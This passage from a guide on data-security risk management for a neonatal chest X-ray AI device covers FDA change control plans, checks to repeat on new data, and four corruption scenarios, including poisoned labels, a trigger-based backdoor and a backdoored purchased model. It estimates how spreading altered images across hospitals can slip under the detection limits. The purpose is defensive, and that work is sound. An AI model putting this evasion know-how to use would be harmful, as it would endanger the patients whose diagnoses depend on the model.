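The drawback of rating exploitability is that it doesn't account for whether anyone wants to attack, so a company could spend heavily on blocking an easy route that nobody will ever use. Ratings also vary between assessors because, as Jayaneththi and colleagues point out, neither ISO 14971 nor TIR57 provides a set formula. The manufacturer should therefore record the reason for each rating so that reviewers can challenge the reason as well as the rating.

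Analysts can still use ordinary probabilities once they assume that the attack has happened. Suppose hospitals use the software on 1,000 newborns with a collapsed lung each year, and doctors notice 80% of its misses. A sound model misses 100 cases, of which 20 go unnoticed. A corrupted model with a sensitivity of 60% misses 400, of which 80 go unnoticed. The attack would delay treatment for about 60 more newborns a year. That figure helps to justify the severity rating, even though nobody can estimate the probability of the attack itself.

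Accidental errors in the same labels need a separate entry with a probability, because the manufacturer can measure their rate by re-reading. Most of the controls will be the same.

### Predetermined change control plans

Hospitals buy new scanners and new X-rays accumulate, so the manufacturer will want to retrain the software after release. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new marketing submission. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer describe certain changes in advance, and the FDA authorises the plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

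The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact. The current version dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review, and replaced one from December 2024. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the guidance covers labelling and quality system duties, and sets out when a change still needs a new submission.

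The December 2024 edition has the same three parts. For the lung software, they could contain the following:

- *Description of modifications*: the manufacturer retrains the model once a year on new chest X-rays from its hospitals, and may add new makes of scanner.
- *Modification protocol*: it manages the new data, retrains, tests and updates the software by fixed methods, with acceptance criteria for each change.
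- *Impact assessment*: it weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and together, including the risk that a new batch is corrupted.

Teaching the software to detect pneumonia as well would probably not qualify, because the changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

The FDA lists sample questions for the protocol in an appendix to the 2024 edition. They include which controls "prevent and identify unauthorized access or manipulation" of the training, tuning and test data, such as the malicious addition or deletion of data, how the manufacturer will trace data problems, and how it will limit the harm from excluding records. The questions are not requirements, but a company with a quarantine log and a hashed manifest can answer these three.

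A plan can also make the company's own checks harder to skip. Suppose the manufacturer includes the 100 re-readings in its protocol, then omits them one year because the radiologists are busy. In the 2024 edition, the FDA treats a change that does not follow the protocol as a deviation from the plan, which in most cases is likely to require a new submission. Omitting the re-readings would save 133 hours but could delay the company by months.

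That gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. Promises are also hard to revise, because the FDA expects that changing an authorised plan will generally need a new submission too. If the protocol names a particular filter, the manufacturer may be stuck with it after somebody publishes a better one. A performance criterion would be more flexible, such as requiring the filters and clinicians together to find at least 80% of planted false labels. The manufacturer would have to discuss with the FDA whether that is specific enough.

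The FDA also recommended in 2024 that manufacturers compare each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. This is a useful defence against slow poisoning. If each update is allowed to lose up to one percentage point of sensitivity against its predecessor, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 90% to 85% while passing every comparison with the previous version. The comparison with the original would reveal the decline.

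The protocol should state that if a new model fails its criteria and the failure cannot be resolved, the manufacturer records the failure and does not implement the change. The FDA allows a repeat test if the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan. The test team should record that cause before repeating the test, because otherwise the repeat could simply give the model another chance to pass by luck.

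Plans can cover automatic updates and local updates that differ between hospitals. Both increase the risk from corrupted data. An automatic update leaves no time for a design review unless the manufacturer builds in a pause. A local update may use one hospital's records alone, so if a technician there alters 250 labels, correct data from 19 other hospitals no longer dilutes the errors. For the lung software, one manual update a year, identical for all users, is safer.

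### Checks to repeat on new data

Suppose the 20 hospitals deliver 1,000 new images each, bringing the collection to 120,000. Approval of the old data does not cover the new images, and tests of the old model do not apply to the new model.

| Check | Repeat it on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and provenance | New images and the old manifest | Someone may have changed old records in storage |
| Patient codes and duplicates | New images against all training and test images | A patient in the test set may have returned for another X-ray |
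| Blinded re-reading | 100 new images per hospital and per age group | Old, correct labels would hide errors in the new batch |
| Statistical filters | The new batch alone, then the whole collection | 250 altered images are 1.25% of the batch but only 0.2% of the collection |
| Model inspection and subgroup tests | The new model | Every parameter may have changed |
| Test set | Fresh cases added by the test team | Repeated use and new scanners make the old set less reliable |

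Unlike the original labels, the new ones may repeat the software's mistakes. The hospitals are now using the software, and their radiologists may see its answer before they write their reports. If it misses a collapsed lung and the radiologist agrees with it, the report becomes a false "not collapsed" label for next year's training, and the model learns to repeat its mistake. The FDA touches on this in a sample question about whether errors in the reference standard are independent of the device's errors or positively correlated with them. The clinicians who re-read new images should not see the software's output, so that their errors stay independent of its errors.

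### Four corruptions

#### One hospital's swapped labels

An export program at one hospital swaps the label codes, writing 0 for "collapsed" and 1 for "not collapsed", so all 5,000 of its labels are wrong. The hashes match because the hospital calculated them after the swap. Data acceptance should still catch the fault at once, because the hospital appears to have 4,750 collapsed lungs where others have about 250, and the clinicians disagree with nearly every label they check.

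A shifted column is harder to notice. If each image receives the label of the next patient in the list, the totals stay the same and only about 9.5% of the labels are wrong, because most patients have healthy lungs. The hospital would pass the re-reading about 1% of the time if the clinicians recognised every error, and 30% of the time if they recognised half. Comparing the labels with the hospital's archive should catch the rest. A short stretch of shifted rows may still pass at a hospital that does not allow this comparison. In a list of 200 images, about 19 labels would be wrong, too few to expose by re-reading 100 images out of 5,000.

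#### Patients in both the training and test sets

The test hospitals supplied no training data, but some patients may have moved between hospitals and so appear in both the training and test sets. Comparing patient codes at data acceptance should find those who have the same code in both sets. The test team has to make this comparison, because the engineers must not see the test set. The team should remove any overlapping patients from the test set rather than the training set, so that the engineers learn nothing about the test patients. The test set therefore needs to start with more than 30 newborns.

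The checks may miss patients who are in both the training and test sets under different hospital codes, because image searches find few pairs of different images from one patient. This would have little effect on overall sensitivity but could matter for newborns. If 6 of the 30 newborns with collapsed lungs in the test set were also in the training set, a model that recognised all six but found only 60% of other newborns' collapsed lungs would have about a 10% chance of passing the test, up from 1.7%.

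#### 250 altered images

If somebody alters the images after export, the hashes no longer match and data acceptance stops the batch. An alteration before export is harder to catch.

Suppose the images contain a trigger and a false "not collapsed" label. If they all come from one hospital and the filter works as well as assumed earlier, that hospital has about 272 flags, far above the limit of 71, and the training stage detects the problem. If they come evenly from all 20 hospitals, each hospital has about 61 flags and passes. The filter still sends about 225 of the altered images to quarantine, where comparison with an unaltered original could expose them. If the trigger is subtle, the filter may flag hardly any. Verification and validation would not reveal the backdoor, because no test image contains the trigger. Trigger reconstruction is then the last check before release that could find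 it, and the whole procedure may fail.

False labels on newborns without a trigger are easier to catch. Even if clinicians recognise only half of the errors, the labels have a 12% chance of passing the re-reading. If the resulting model's sensitivity has fallen to 60%, it has a 1.7% chance of passing verification. The chance of passing both checks is about 1 in 500, provided the checks are independent. They would not be independent if the same clinicians labelled the test images and tended to overlook the same small collapses.

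#### A backdoored purchased model

Here the manufacturer's own 100,000 X-rays are correct, so they pass every check at data acceptance, and the model can pass verification and validation too. Model inspection at the training stage, done on delivery and again after fine-tuning, should catch the backdoor, but its success rate on clinical X-ray models is unknown. This corruption is the most likely of the four to reach patients.

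The best defence may come much earlier, during planning. The manufacturer can train one version from the purchased model and another from scratch. If the version trained from scratch also meets the specification, the manufacturer can use it and avoid the risk from the purchased model. If the manufacturer needs the purchased model, it should record that in the risk file. The rule about retraining from verified data must also cover the starting model, because a new run that begins with the same backdoored parameters may produce a model with the same backdoor.

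### Published frameworks

In October 2023, Jayaneththi and colleagues searched the catalogue of the British Standards Institution and the first pages of Google results for a suitable existing framework. They narrowed 112 standards and frameworks down to nine that covered risk management in information security, AI or medical devices. None dealt specifically with data security for medical AI models. According to their summary, only ISO/IEC 27005, a general information security standard, offered a structured way to calculate risk. Only a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explained how to implement its controls, though only through examples.

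The search predates both AAMI CR515 and the FDA's draft guidance of 2025, so the gap is probably smaller now.

In a companion paper, *Towards the Development of a Data Security Risk Management Framework*, Jayaneththi, Mc Caffery and Regan propose a framework based on TIR57. It would list threats, vulnerabilities and controls, assign each item to a phase of the model's development, and include a method for calculating risk. When they wrote the paper, the team still had to write the framework, have experts review it and try it out at one company, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

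The proposal by Jayaneththi and colleagues starts with a catalogue of threats, which makes a company less likely to overlook one. The lung software's procedure starts with the design stages, which makes clear who has to do what before work may continue. A manufacturer could use the catalogue to write its threat model at the planning stage, then follow the design stages to carry out the controls.

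Their plan to list the new threats that each control can introduce would improve the procedure. For the lung software, for example, the quarantine log records exactly which altered images the filters caught and which ones clinicians returned to the dataset, and an insider could use it to learn what gets through. The manufacturer should restrict access to the log as strictly as access to the test set. Blinded re-reading also introduces a risk, since it exposes more patients' images to more people.

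The planned guidance on judging the remaining risk covers penetration tests of AI models. These tests would suit attacks on a finished model better than false labels in old hospital records. Deliberately planting errors in the records is a more direct test for false labels.

Mitra and colleagues offer a different framework, with tools that help analysts model a medical device as a system of connected parts, each of which controls or informs another, and search public databases for known weaknesses in those parts. They concentrate on false data that reaches a device during use. In an earlier manual analysis of 15 AI devices, they judged 11 susceptible to such attacks. The method does not examine training data, but the manufacturer could extend the system model back from the finished software to the hospitals' image archives. If a public database listed a flaw in one hospital's archive software,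 the manufacturer would assign a higher exploitability to tampering with that hospital's X-rays and could re-read more of them.
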